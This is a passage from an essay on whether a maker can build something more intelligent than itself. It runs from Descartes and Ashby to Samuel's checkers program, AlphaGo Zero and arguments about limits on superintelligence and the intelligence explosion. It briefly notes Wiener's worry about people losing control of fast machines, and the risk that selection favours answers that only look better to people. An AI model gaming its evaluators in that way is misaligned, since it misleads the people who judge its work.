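People can make things that surpass them in some abilities, though many products fall short of their makers. In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly points out that puppets can't breathe and statues don't reproduce, but he also lists exceptions, such as children who surpass their parents and pocket calculators that do arithmetic thousands of times better than the people who use them. Similarly, a crane can lift more than the engineer who designed it. So anyone who thinks a maker can't build something more intelligent than itself needs a reason to treat intelligence differently from strength or speed.

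### Descartes's principle

The best-known version of the belief is in René Descartes's *Meditations* (1641), which holds that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. Descartes used this principle to argue for God. He reasoned that he had an idea of an infinitely perfect being but was not perfect enough to be its source, so such a being must exist and have given him the idea.

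Descartes recognised only a few grades of reality. An infinite substance has more reality than a finite one, and a finite substance has more than its properties, such as its shape. A chess player and a machine that beats him are both finite substances, so this ranking doesn't rule out people building such a machine. But Descartes also wrote that the more perfect can't come from the less perfect, and someone who counts intelligence as a perfection could use this to argue that people can't build a machine more intelligent than themselves.

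Critics challenged Descartes' principle that the total cause of a thing must be at least as perfect as the thing itself. They pointed to flies, which people then believed could come from sun, rain and earth, all of them lifeless. Descartes replied that animals have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, and that if they did, sun, rain and earth could not be their total cause. The second reply would protect the principle from any counterexample, because whenever a product surpassed its apparent source, Descartes could say that something else had contributed. But it also means the principle doesn't limit what designers can build, since a designer is never the total cause of a machine.

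The argument from design applies a similar idea to the whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence* traces it to the ancient Greeks and quotes a version from Cleanthes, a character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). Cleanthes calls the world one great machine made of countless lesser machines. He infers that its maker has a mind like ours, but with much greater abilities, in proportion to the work.

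Another of Hume's characters, Philo, answers with the example of a ship. Someone who admires a fine ship may think the carpenter was a genius, then learn that he was a "stupid mechanic" who copied a craft that others had improved over many ages by trial and error. The carpenter can build a far better ship than he could have invented, because most of the design came from earlier builders.

### What Lovelace said about the Analytical Engine

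In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to *originate* anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People have quoted her ever since to argue that a computer can only give back what its programmer put in.

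Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in 1950. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machine she knew about, and that her remark didn't imply that no machine could ever think for itself. He added that the Analytical Engine, with enough speed and memory, could have imitated any other digital computer, so it could have originated something if any other digital computer could.

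Turing also considered two stronger versions of the remark. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He answered that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had guessed at a result instead of working it out. Someone might object that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, but he pointed out that the same is true when a person or a book surprises him.

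Alan Turing thought the belief that machines can't surprise us came from a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page or two. A programmer who enters them has, in a sense, entered every possible good game of chess, but he doesn't know what those games are.

This is a good reply to the claim that nothing new can come out of a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine can be more intelligent than its maker. A pocket calculator can surprise me with the product of two long numbers without having better judgment than I do.

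### Ashby's chess player

In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine could surpass its designer's judgment. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already written that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", in a 1950 article that Scientific American has reprinted as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*. But a machine can win simply by calculating further ahead, using its designer's own way of judging positions. Ashby excluded such wins because they would show only that the machine was faster. He required the machine to develop better criteria for judging a position than its designer had supplied.

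The designer can't simply write these criteria in, because he doesn't have them. As Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* points out, a machine whose programmer lists all the good moves can be no better than the programmer. Ashby's alternative was to combine random variation with selection:

1. A random source, such as electrical noise, alters the way the machine chooses its moves.
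2. The machine plays with the alteration and records the result.
3. It keeps alterations that lead to wins and discards those that lead to losses.
4. It repeats this many times.

Like a dog breeder, the designer doesn't have to know why an alteration works, and he might have rejected it if someone had suggested it.

"Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", a later essay by Ashby, explains how random noise can produce good chess. It appears with the chess article in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected papers. Ashby said that ideas are easy to produce and the hard part is choosing between them. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, about 73 binary digits would encode it. Ashby treated each molecule in a cubic centimetre of air as producing a binary digit whenever a collision turned it left or right. He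 calculated that the molecules spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, but they also spell out every false equation of the same length. A doodling child might write the true equation too, but wouldn't prefer it to one that gives the sum as 2.

Ashby then considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than its designer can. He compared this to a medieval engineer's claim that no machine can amplify a man's power, because it can't give out more work than he puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running without breaking the law of conservation of energy, because most of the energy comes from the coal.

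Selection can work in two stages as well, with a small selection setting off a much larger one. Suppose I know two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decide to telephone Green. Choosing between the two is one bit of selection. My secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

In this example the extra information comes from the directory, which somebody had to compile. The chess machine gets its extra information from its games. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* therefore says that the machine's true designer is the explicit designer together with the environment. A game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. After a thousand games the machine could have received up to about 1,600 bits that its designer never gave it. The random source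 supplies things to try, but only the results show which are good. Descartes could accept this, since the designer was only part of the cause.

The method may be far too slow, as Ashby knew. Suppose a solution has a thousand parts with a hundred options each. A machine that can test only complete solutions may have to search through 100¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, which no computer could ever finish. If it can test each part separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, or little more than a day at one test per second. Ashby expected that many real problems could be divided, at least partly, into parts that can be tested separately.

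One of his illustrations of the difficulty contains a mistake. He imagined a chessboard with ten pieces on each side, each with six possible moves, and put the options at each turn at 6¹⁰, as though all ten pieces moved at once. He concluded that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for each player. But a player moves only one piece at a time, so there are about 60 options per turn and 60⁴, or 13 million, sequences, which his machine would check in 13 seconds. His argument didn't depend on this example, but brute calculation was much closer to beating chess players than he thought.

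### Machines that build machines

The mathematician John von Neumann argued at a symposium in 1948 that a machine can build another more complicated than itself, provided the first is complicated enough. This seems impossible for simpler machines because the first machine would have to contain a complete plan of the second as well as the equipment to carry it out. McCulloch, in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a lecture from 1952, says that all our experience with simple machines fits this limit.

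John von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by loose parts, with three components. A builder reads a description on a tape and makes whatever it describes. A copier duplicates the tape. A controller runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine. If the tape describes these three components, the machine builds another like itself, which can do the same.

The tape doesn't need to contain a complete description of itself, because the machine uses it in two ways. The builder follows the tape as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Cells do much the same with DNA, whose structure biologists discovered five years after von Neumann's talk.

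The tape can also describe an extra device, which every descendant will then have. If a copying error happens to improve the device, later generations inherit the improvement, so a lineage of machines can become more complicated over time. In von Neumann's account, complexity can hold steady or rise only if the machines are complex enough to have a builder, a copier and a controller. A simpler machine can make only things simpler than itself, so its line soon runs out.

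But something more complicated isn't necessarily more intelligent. The argument removes one supposed law of nature, but it doesn't show that humans are above whatever threshold applies to building minds. In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, Kelly worries that we may be below it. A frog's mind obviously can't invent a better mind, and a chimpanzee's probably can't either. Kelly says that being able to imagine a mind greater than our own doesn't mean we can create one, and that we may be little better at it than a chimpanzee. He calls the belief that every possible mind is within our reach an act of faith.

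Nobody has proved that a maker can build something more intelligent than itself. But people, unlike frogs, can set up a process of variation and selection, and we can find out how intelligent a thing that process can produce only by trying it.

### Wiener and Samuel

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, tried it with checkers, which the British call draughts. His program judged a position by adding up measurements of it, such as how freely the pieces could move, after multiplying each by a weight:

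score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program. Samuel supplied a list of measurements of a position that he thought might matter, but he left the program to find their weights, including whether each should count for or against a player. The program scored the current position, then looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. If the two estimates disagreed, it adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to the second. It practised against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed.

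Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought this refuted the popular view that people can get out of a machine only what they put in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He admitted that the checkers program could consider only a fixed list of factors, but said that it showed originality in its tactics and even in the weights it settled on for those factors. It was still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. Wiener expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level for a long time, although that level might keep rising.

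Wiener thought such machines could be dangerous as well as effective. They work so fast that people may not understand what one is doing until it has finished, and by then criticism is useless.

Samuel replied in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* includes his statement that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. He wrote that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

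Samuel wrote this even though his program had learned to beat him. He could consistently say that he had supplied the program's goal but not its skill, since he had decided that it should try to win at checkers and it had found weights that he didn't know. But that undermines most of his claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in. Good weights had come out, and Samuel had put in only a procedure for finding them.

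Samuel's either-or also doesn't show that machines can't have wills. Anyone who accepts that brains are physical systems already thinks people's actions are in some sense mechanical, and many philosophers think people have wills anyway. Someone who holds both views can think a machine could have a will too, without believing in magic.

Samuel did not underrate computers. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an older paper of Wiener's and criticised him for assuming in 1952 that computers would always be severely limited. He also called Wiener's later worry about automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that events had largely failed to justify it. The two men disagreed mostly about whether people would stay in control, but a machine can play better than its maker without having a will of its own.

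### Go without human teachers

Samuel chose what his program should measure, so a critic could still say that its judgment came from him. That objection mostly doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero, a program Google DeepMind published in 2017. It learned the board game Go without human games or instructions about which features of a position mattered. It started with the rules and a neural network full of random numbers.

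For any position, the network produces a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program played against itself. Before each move it explored about 1,600 continuations, using the network's own estimates to decide which to look at. This search gave it a new set of probabilities, π, usually better than the network's first guess. When the game was over, the program recorded the result z as +1 or −1 and adjusted the network to make this quantity smaller:

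(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner. The second part shrinks as the network's first guess comes closer to what the search recommends. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network something better to imitate. DeepMind's full formula also has a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had learned partly from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. The researchers also trained a similar network on expert human games. It predicted human experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was a weaker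 player.

AlphaGo Zero looks ahead, so Ashby might suspect that it wins by calculation. But the researchers also tested the network without search, playing whichever move it rated highest in the current position. It was almost as strong as the first version of AlphaGo, which used search and had beaten the European champion 5–0 in 2015. The program had learned most of its criteria for judging a position on its own, and they were very good.

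AlphaGo Zero's designers supplied the rules, the scoring, the type of network and the search procedure, and they built in the fact that a Go position is equally good when rotated or reflected. But they didn't supply the judgment that won the games, because no human had it.

Ashby's explanation of where the extra information comes from needs a small change for AlphaGo Zero, which played only against itself, in an environment that consisted entirely of rules its designers had given it. Apart from random numbers, it received nothing else from outside. Yet it discovered consequences of the rules that people had not found in more than two thousand years of playing Go. This illustrates, on a much larger scale, Turing's point that one can know a fact without knowing what follows from it.

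Even in Go, a program that plays better than its makers overall can play worse in some positions. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 games out of 15 against KataGo, a program that also learned by self-play and normally beats any professional. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones while distracting it elsewhere, a tactic a human opponent would have noticed. Pelrine had learned it from researchers who had trained another program to find KataGo's weaknesses.

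### Has any brain ever done it?

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Billions of people have lived, he said, but no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. He concluded that one brain can't do it in one lifetime. Like Humphrys, he thinks that most of our intelligence lies outside our heads. He argued that if anyone builds a superhuman machine, it will be civilisation as a whole, and that a machine merely more intelligent than one person would be no more able to design its own successor than one person is.

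The fact that billions of people have failed to build something more intelligent than themselves is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost none of them tried and nobody had a computer until the 1940s. Chollet's claim about civilisation is more convincing. Hume's Philo made the same point about the ship, and AlphaGo Zero's designers also inherited computers, mathematics and decades of research from other people.

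But Chollet's argument doesn't count against the feasibility argument, because "people" there can mean all of us together. Chollet expected civilisation to produce superhuman AI. He was arguing against the intelligence explosion, Good's idea that machines would rapidly design better and better successors.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied on his blog in December 2017. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains how individuals have changed history, and mentioned William James Sidis, a child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But he noted that our species has made significant progress in 200,000 years, and argued that simulating a larger and faster population of average people would speed up scientific discovery. So even if it takes a civilisation to design a more intelligent machine, machines might make up much of that civilisation.

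Barak doesn't expect progress to come mainly from such a simulation. He disagrees with Chollet about science, which he thinks has been accelerating because each advance provides tools for the next. For example, engineers use quantum physics to build computers, which physicists use to do physics. He expects science to keep accelerating, though its past acceleration doesn't guarantee that it will.

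Neither man's argument justifies the belief that a product can't surpass its maker. Samuel's program was already a counterexample, and AlphaGo Zero is a much stronger one. These machines surpassed their makers only at a game, but that is enough to disprove the general principle.

Games are unusually easy to learn in this way. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days without harming anyone. Ashby hoped that a machine might one day find an economic system that kept unemployment, crime and poverty below chosen limits. The machine could measure all three, but it couldn't try out millions of economies on real people, and results from a simulated economy would be only as reliable as the simulation. Other tasks, such as deciding which of two moral theories is better, have no agreed score.

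On tasks where people can't recognise a better answer, selection may favour answers that only look better to them. A machine that surpassed us at everything would have to surpass us at these tasks too, and winning at checkers or Go can't show that it would.

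## Is there room above the human level?

A machine can far surpass people only if human intelligence falls well short of the best that is possible. In some games, the best human players are already close to that limit. Marion Tinsley, the leading checkers player of the twentieth century, lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years. In 2007 computer scientists proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so even a perfect machine would have had little room to improve on him. But in Go, AlphaGo Zero found a great deal that professionals had missed. Whether intelligence in general is more like checkers or Go depends partly on what has limited human intelligence.

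### What holds brains back

Many of the brain's limits come from biology rather than from thinking itself. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists several. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits brain size. Neurons send signals slowly, and the tiny channels that make them fire are unreliable. In larger brains, wiring takes up a larger share of the space, leaving less for the cells that do the computing.

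Brains also need a lot of energy. An adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a newborn's uses 65 per cent, and communication within the human cortex accounts for 80 per cent of the energy the cortex uses. Our ancestors had to get that energy from food. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million human brains.

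People also have limited time. A scientist may need 25 years to reach the frontier of her subject and has perhaps 40 more to work there, and most of her skill is lost when she dies. The owner of a trained program can preserve its skill by keeping copies.

These limits may prevent evolution from doing much better with neurons in a body that has to be born and fed, but most of them don't apply to computers. Sotala expects extra intelligence to stop bringing much benefit at some point. He sees no obvious reason why that point should be the level our biology reached, though he admits that nobody knows where it is.

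The benefits of ability don't seem to level off before the top of the human range, as they might if the ceiling on intelligence were just above it. Sotala cites an American study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able young people for decades. About 1 per cent of the general population hold a patent. Among participants in the top 1 per cent of ability, 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter and 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter held one, as did 19 per cent of a group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level. Ability may not explain the whole difference, because talented children may also get better teachers and more encouragement.

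### How fast could a machine think?

Bostrom compares the brain's hardware with a computer's. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times the rate. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, while light, which can carry signals between processors, travels 2.5 million times as fast. A nerve signal takes at least 1.25 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long, and light travels 375 kilometres in that time.

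This doesn't mean a machine would think ten million times as fast as a person, because a processor does very little in one cycle. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and billions of neurons work at once in a brain. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence wrote in 2016 that, on the best estimates, brains still did far more computing than machines. Nobody knows how many processor cycles it would take to match a moment of human thought.

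Suppose engineers could run a human-level mind 1,000 times faster than a brain. The machine would do a year of thinking in about 8.8 hours and a forty-year career's worth in about fifteen days, even if every thought it had was one a person could have had.

The rest of the world wouldn't speed up. The machine would wait nearly three years of its own time for the result of a one-day experiment. Its speed would therefore help much more in mathematics than in a subject like ecology, where researchers may have to wait for a forest to grow.

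### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The hardware figures directly support only the possibility of a speed superintelligence.

The main argument for expecting large numbers of machine minds is that programs can be copied. If one program can do a job, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Fast signals also let the copies share what they find. Lawrence points out that machines exchange gigabits of information a second and people only a few bits, so people never share most of what they work out.

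Making a mind faster and making more copies of it help with different kinds of work. *New report*, the announcement of Yudkowsky's paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, contrasts the two. A thousand copies can split up the work of testing a million molecules as possible drugs. They can't split up a proof in which each step depends on the one before, though a single fast mind could finish it sooner.

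Neither speed nor numbers guarantees better thinking. The AI researcher Toby Walsh gives the example of a dog, which would still think like a dog if it thought much faster. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that a dog given thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, since its neurons are much like ours. He concedes that this is speculation until someone can simulate a dog. Walsh seems right about the dog, but the machine in the example above starts with a human-level mind, and speeding up a physicist's thinking would be much more useful than speeding up a dog's.

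Comparing species gives evidence that minds can differ in quality. Sotala reports Yudkowsky's observation that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. It is also arranged somewhat differently, but the difference in what the two species can do is enormous, so a large gain in ability doesn't always need an enormous increase in hardware. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from individual brains, because humans also accumulate knowledge over generations. If learning to do that was a one-time gain, there may be no equivalent step above the human level.

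### Are people already universal?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. On this view, a machine could have more speed and memory than we do, but not a kind of understanding that we can't have. We could also make up the difference in speed and memory by using computers ourselves.

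Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine, however intelligent, can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could not. A more intelligent machine could only solve problems more efficiently, as a quantum computer would when factoring large numbers. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time could also carry out any program, so people and the best possible machine can eventually compute the same things.

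Two systems that can eventually complete the same computation may take very different amounts of time. A person who performed one step a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years for a billion steps, which a laptop can do in about a second. With enough extra memory, a home computer from the 1980s could eventually run any program that a modern data centre can, but nobody would call them equally capable.

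Being able to carry out every program also doesn't show that people can understand everything. The man in Searle's Chinese room follows the rules perfectly but understands none of the conversation. Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument that people can understand anything that can be explained. McGinn, who thinks the answer to the mind–body problem may be beyond human understanding, would reject that claim, though neither view has been proved.

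Even if Deutsch is right, his view still allows for a machine that differs from us only in speed and memory, and such a machine could outperform us at nearly everything. A theory so long that a person would need 300 years to learn it would be explicable in his sense, but no human would live long enough to understand it. A machine that learned 1,000 times as fast could master it in under four months.

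Deutsch doubts that this would change much. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes his remark that he saw no reason to single out AI because "we already have billions of humans", and replies that being digital is a large advantage in itself, since programs are fast, easy to copy and easier to coordinate around a goal. Billions of humans can't all be taught virology in a day and put to work on the same virus. If people kept up by leaving most of the thinking to computers, that would hardly show that people are as intelligent as machines.

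### A world that is hard to predict

Lawrence argues that the limit on intelligence comes from the world outside the mind. To choose well, an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to. The world is too complicated to simulate exactly, so every prediction relies on simplifications. The errors from these simplifications accumulate, so beyond a certain point extra computing power hardly improves the predictions.

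*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives an example in which the position of an object each second depends on its position the second before:

x(t) = x(t − 1)² − 1.9

If the object starts at 0.5, it moves to −1.65, then to about 0.82, and never settles into a pattern. An observer who knew the exact starting point could predict its position forever, but if the measurement is off by one ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast goes badly wrong after about 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately extends the forecast to 74 seconds, only one and a half times as long.

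The reason is that errors in such a system multiply. The two figures imply that an error grows by about 1.7 times a second on average, so measuring ten times more accurately buys only about four more seconds. If a small initial error e grows at a rate λ until it reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, E, the forecast lasts for

T = (1/λ) × ln(E/e)

When the length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, an observer has to multiply the accuracy to add a fixed amount of time to the forecast. Many real systems behave like this, including the weather. Some meteorologists think that no amount of data will extend detailed local forecasts beyond about 15 or 16 days.

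The mathematics is sound and would limit a superintelligence as strictly as it limits us, but it doesn't establish how close people are to the limit. Lawrence tends to agree with Bostrom that greater intelligence will keep bringing benefits until far beyond our level, though he doubts that the results will be as unimaginable as Bostrom claims.

Some people are clearly better than the ordinary forecaster at predicting political events. Sotala describes a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. On a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5, the best volunteers, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 in the first year and the others scored 0.37. The superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about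 events 100 days away. They often spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, so they probably weren't considering vastly more possibilities than the others.

Superforecasters are people, so their success doesn't show how far a machine could surpass the best of us. Sotala argues that a machine could do better because human working memory is small. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they tend to consider about three causes and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. One superforecaster weighed reasons why Saudi Arabia might or might not agree to cut oil production and concluded that the answer "felt no-ish". He was right, but a larger working memory might have let him work out how those reasons affected one another.

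Another limit is the supply of feedback. According to research that Sotala cites, chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges become experts because they quickly find out when they are wrong. Clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers do much worse, because their feedback is slow or unclear, or because what they predict is close to random. A machine would face the same difficulty, however fast it thought. But a field's predictability depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory of the atmosphere.

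Many tasks also don't require long predictions. Nobody can say where a broom balanced upright on a finger would land if left alone for a minute, but a person can keep it up by watching it and moving the finger. Better thinking can help an agent react sooner or prepare for several outcomes at once. It can help even more with a mathematical proof, which doesn't depend on unpredictable events like the weather.

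*Limits of the Technological Singularity* disputes the claim that machines will be billions of times more intelligent than people, but accepts that they may be somewhat better, which is already above the human level. It also accepts that small advantages can matter. A trader who can see the market five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate it, and employers will prefer an accountant who saves them 3 per cent more tax.

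### No free lunch

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a superintelligence can be defined but not built. He draws on David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

Suppose you have to guess the next digit after 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0, which fits the pattern, and half continue with 1. If every sequence is equally likely, someone who follows the pattern will be right half the time, the same as someone who tosses a coin or always bets against the pattern.

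The theorem averages over all possible worlds, and in most of them past experience would be no help in predicting the future. In the actual world, the sun keeps rising and unsupported objects keep falling, so methods that look for patterns do better than methods that don't.

Hoel sees this difficulty and says he doesn't want to rely on the theorem directly. He prefers the broader principle that a brain or network adapted to one kind of problem becomes worse at others. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that could outcompete every species in that species' own habitat. It would have to breed faster than bacteria and hunt better than killer whales, and no such creature could exist.

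Trade-offs of this kind are real, as Kelly and Tooby also argued, but they are unavoidable only when a design already makes the best use of its resources. Engineers can make a bad car both faster and cheaper to run. To rule out superintelligence, Hoel would have to show that nothing could improve on the human brain in one respect without doing worse in another, even with far more energy and space.

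Hoel's examples also set the standard too high. He asks for a single mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker and tells funny stories. A machine could play imperfect Go and still be better than every human at all three. He has since acknowledged that single systems now do well at many different tasks. He expects to see human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

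### Diminishing returns

Even if nothing prevents machines from surpassing human intelligence, each further improvement might be harder than the last. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* tested this with the chess program Stockfish by varying how many positions it examined before choosing a move in each of 100 unfinished games. The paper compared its choices with the three best moves from a search of 17 billion positions, which took about four hours. Longer searches helped a great deal at first, but Stockfish was no more likely to find one of those three moves after examining a billion positions than after 8 million.

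The returns in this experiment diminished, but only far above the human level. The curve began to flatten at around half a million positions, which Stockfish can examine in about a second, and at that setting it plays better than any human. The experiment also used Stockfish's own judgement as the standard, so it couldn't detect moves that were better than the ones Stockfish preferred. Better judgement could still improve play after the returns on more searching had diminished. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, beat Stockfish convincingly in a match of 1,000 games while examining far fewer positions.

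Walsh argues that researchers tend to make the easiest advances first, so a system might improve itself forever without getting past a certain level. For example, if its first improvement adds half a unit of intelligence, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, the total gain will never exceed one unit.

Yampolskiy replies that diminishing gains needn't have a limit. The sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

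grows beyond any number, although each term is smaller than the last. This is correct, but it offers less than it seems to. The sum takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, and about 10⁴³ to pass 100. A machine that improved like this would have no ceiling and would soon seem to be standing still.

Walsh's own example also leaves room above the human level. If a human-level machine has one unit of intelligence, a gain of almost one unit would nearly double that. Walsh is arguing against an intelligence explosion, not against the possibility that machines will surpass people.

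### Does "above human" mean an explosion?

Good predicted an intelligence explosion because designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed us at every intellectual activity would design better machines than we can, and those would design even better ones.

Good's reasoning requires a machine that is better than its makers, but it also requires that an increase in intelligence bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis. Walsh objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability at it. Yampolskiy thinks this is probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion. He answers that a machine superior to people in every domain would also be superior at AI research, so it would improve its successors if improvement is possible. But that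 doesn't establish how large or how quick the improvements would be.

Small differences in the assumptions have large effects. Suppose, setting aside the difficulty of measuring intelligence on a single scale, that the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If every later generation also gains 10 per cent, the fiftieth successor will be 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. If each generation's percentage gain is instead half the previous one's, no successor will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first machine.

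The time between generations also matters. If each takes a year, the fiftieth successor arrives after fifty years, which gives people plenty of time to react. If each generation works faster in proportion to its intelligence, the intervals shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many generations in 11 years. A shortage of chips, the time it takes to build a factory, or some other limit would interrupt that.

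Nobody knows which assumptions are closest to the truth. A machine could also get far above the human level without any of this happening. Human engineers might improve it over a century, and the machine itself might never design anything.

### The limits of physics

Walsh also points out that the universe sets limits on any machine. One of the best known is the physicist Rolf Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit of information:

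E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer with a finite supply of energy can therefore erase only a finite number of bits. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid this limit, but the speed of light and other physical laws would still constrain them.

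So intelligence can't grow without limit. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may lie too far beyond us to matter in practice. He also suggests that the constants of physics might change, but this is much more speculative, and his reply doesn't depend on it.

A rough calculation supports him. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at Landauer's minimum. If its 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on ten signals a second, probably an overestimate, it handles 10¹⁵ signals a second. The limit allows almost seven million times as many erasures. A signal at a synapse may involve more computation than erasing one bit, so the comparison could be badly off. But even if each signal counted as a thousand erasures, a machine could do nearly seven thousand times as much computing as a brain on the same 20 watts.

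## Does any theorem rule it out?

The laws of physics limit what machines can do, but the limit seems to lie far above the human level. Some philosophers and computer scientists think logic or mathematics sets a much lower limit. If they could prove it, no amount of progress would get machines past that limit, just as no amount of skill at drawing will let anyone square a circle with ruler and compasses.

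A theorem describes mathematical objects, such as sets of axioms or probability distributions. Using one to rule out a machine more intelligent than humans requires a premise that connects those objects to minds and machines. Critics of such arguments mostly accept the mathematics and dispute the premise.

### What Gödel proved

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system that includes the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system can't prove. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all so definite that a machine could list every provable statement. It is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms.

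Gödel gave every formula a number, which turned statements about what is provable into statements about numbers. He then constructed a formula, G, that amounts to "G is not provable in this system". If the system could prove G, it could also prove that G is provable, because checking a proof takes only simple arithmetic. That would contradict G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, and since that is what G amounts to, G is true.

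Written out, G is a statement about arithmetic rather than about itself. It is equivalent to the claim that a particular, very long equation has no whole-number solutions. Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the new system has an unprovable truth of its own. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's game

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the theorem proves minds are not machines:

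1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. Someone with enough paper could write them down as rules and axioms, so the machine corresponds to a formal system, and it can produce as true only what that system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which it can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
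4. The person can therefore do something the machine can't, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

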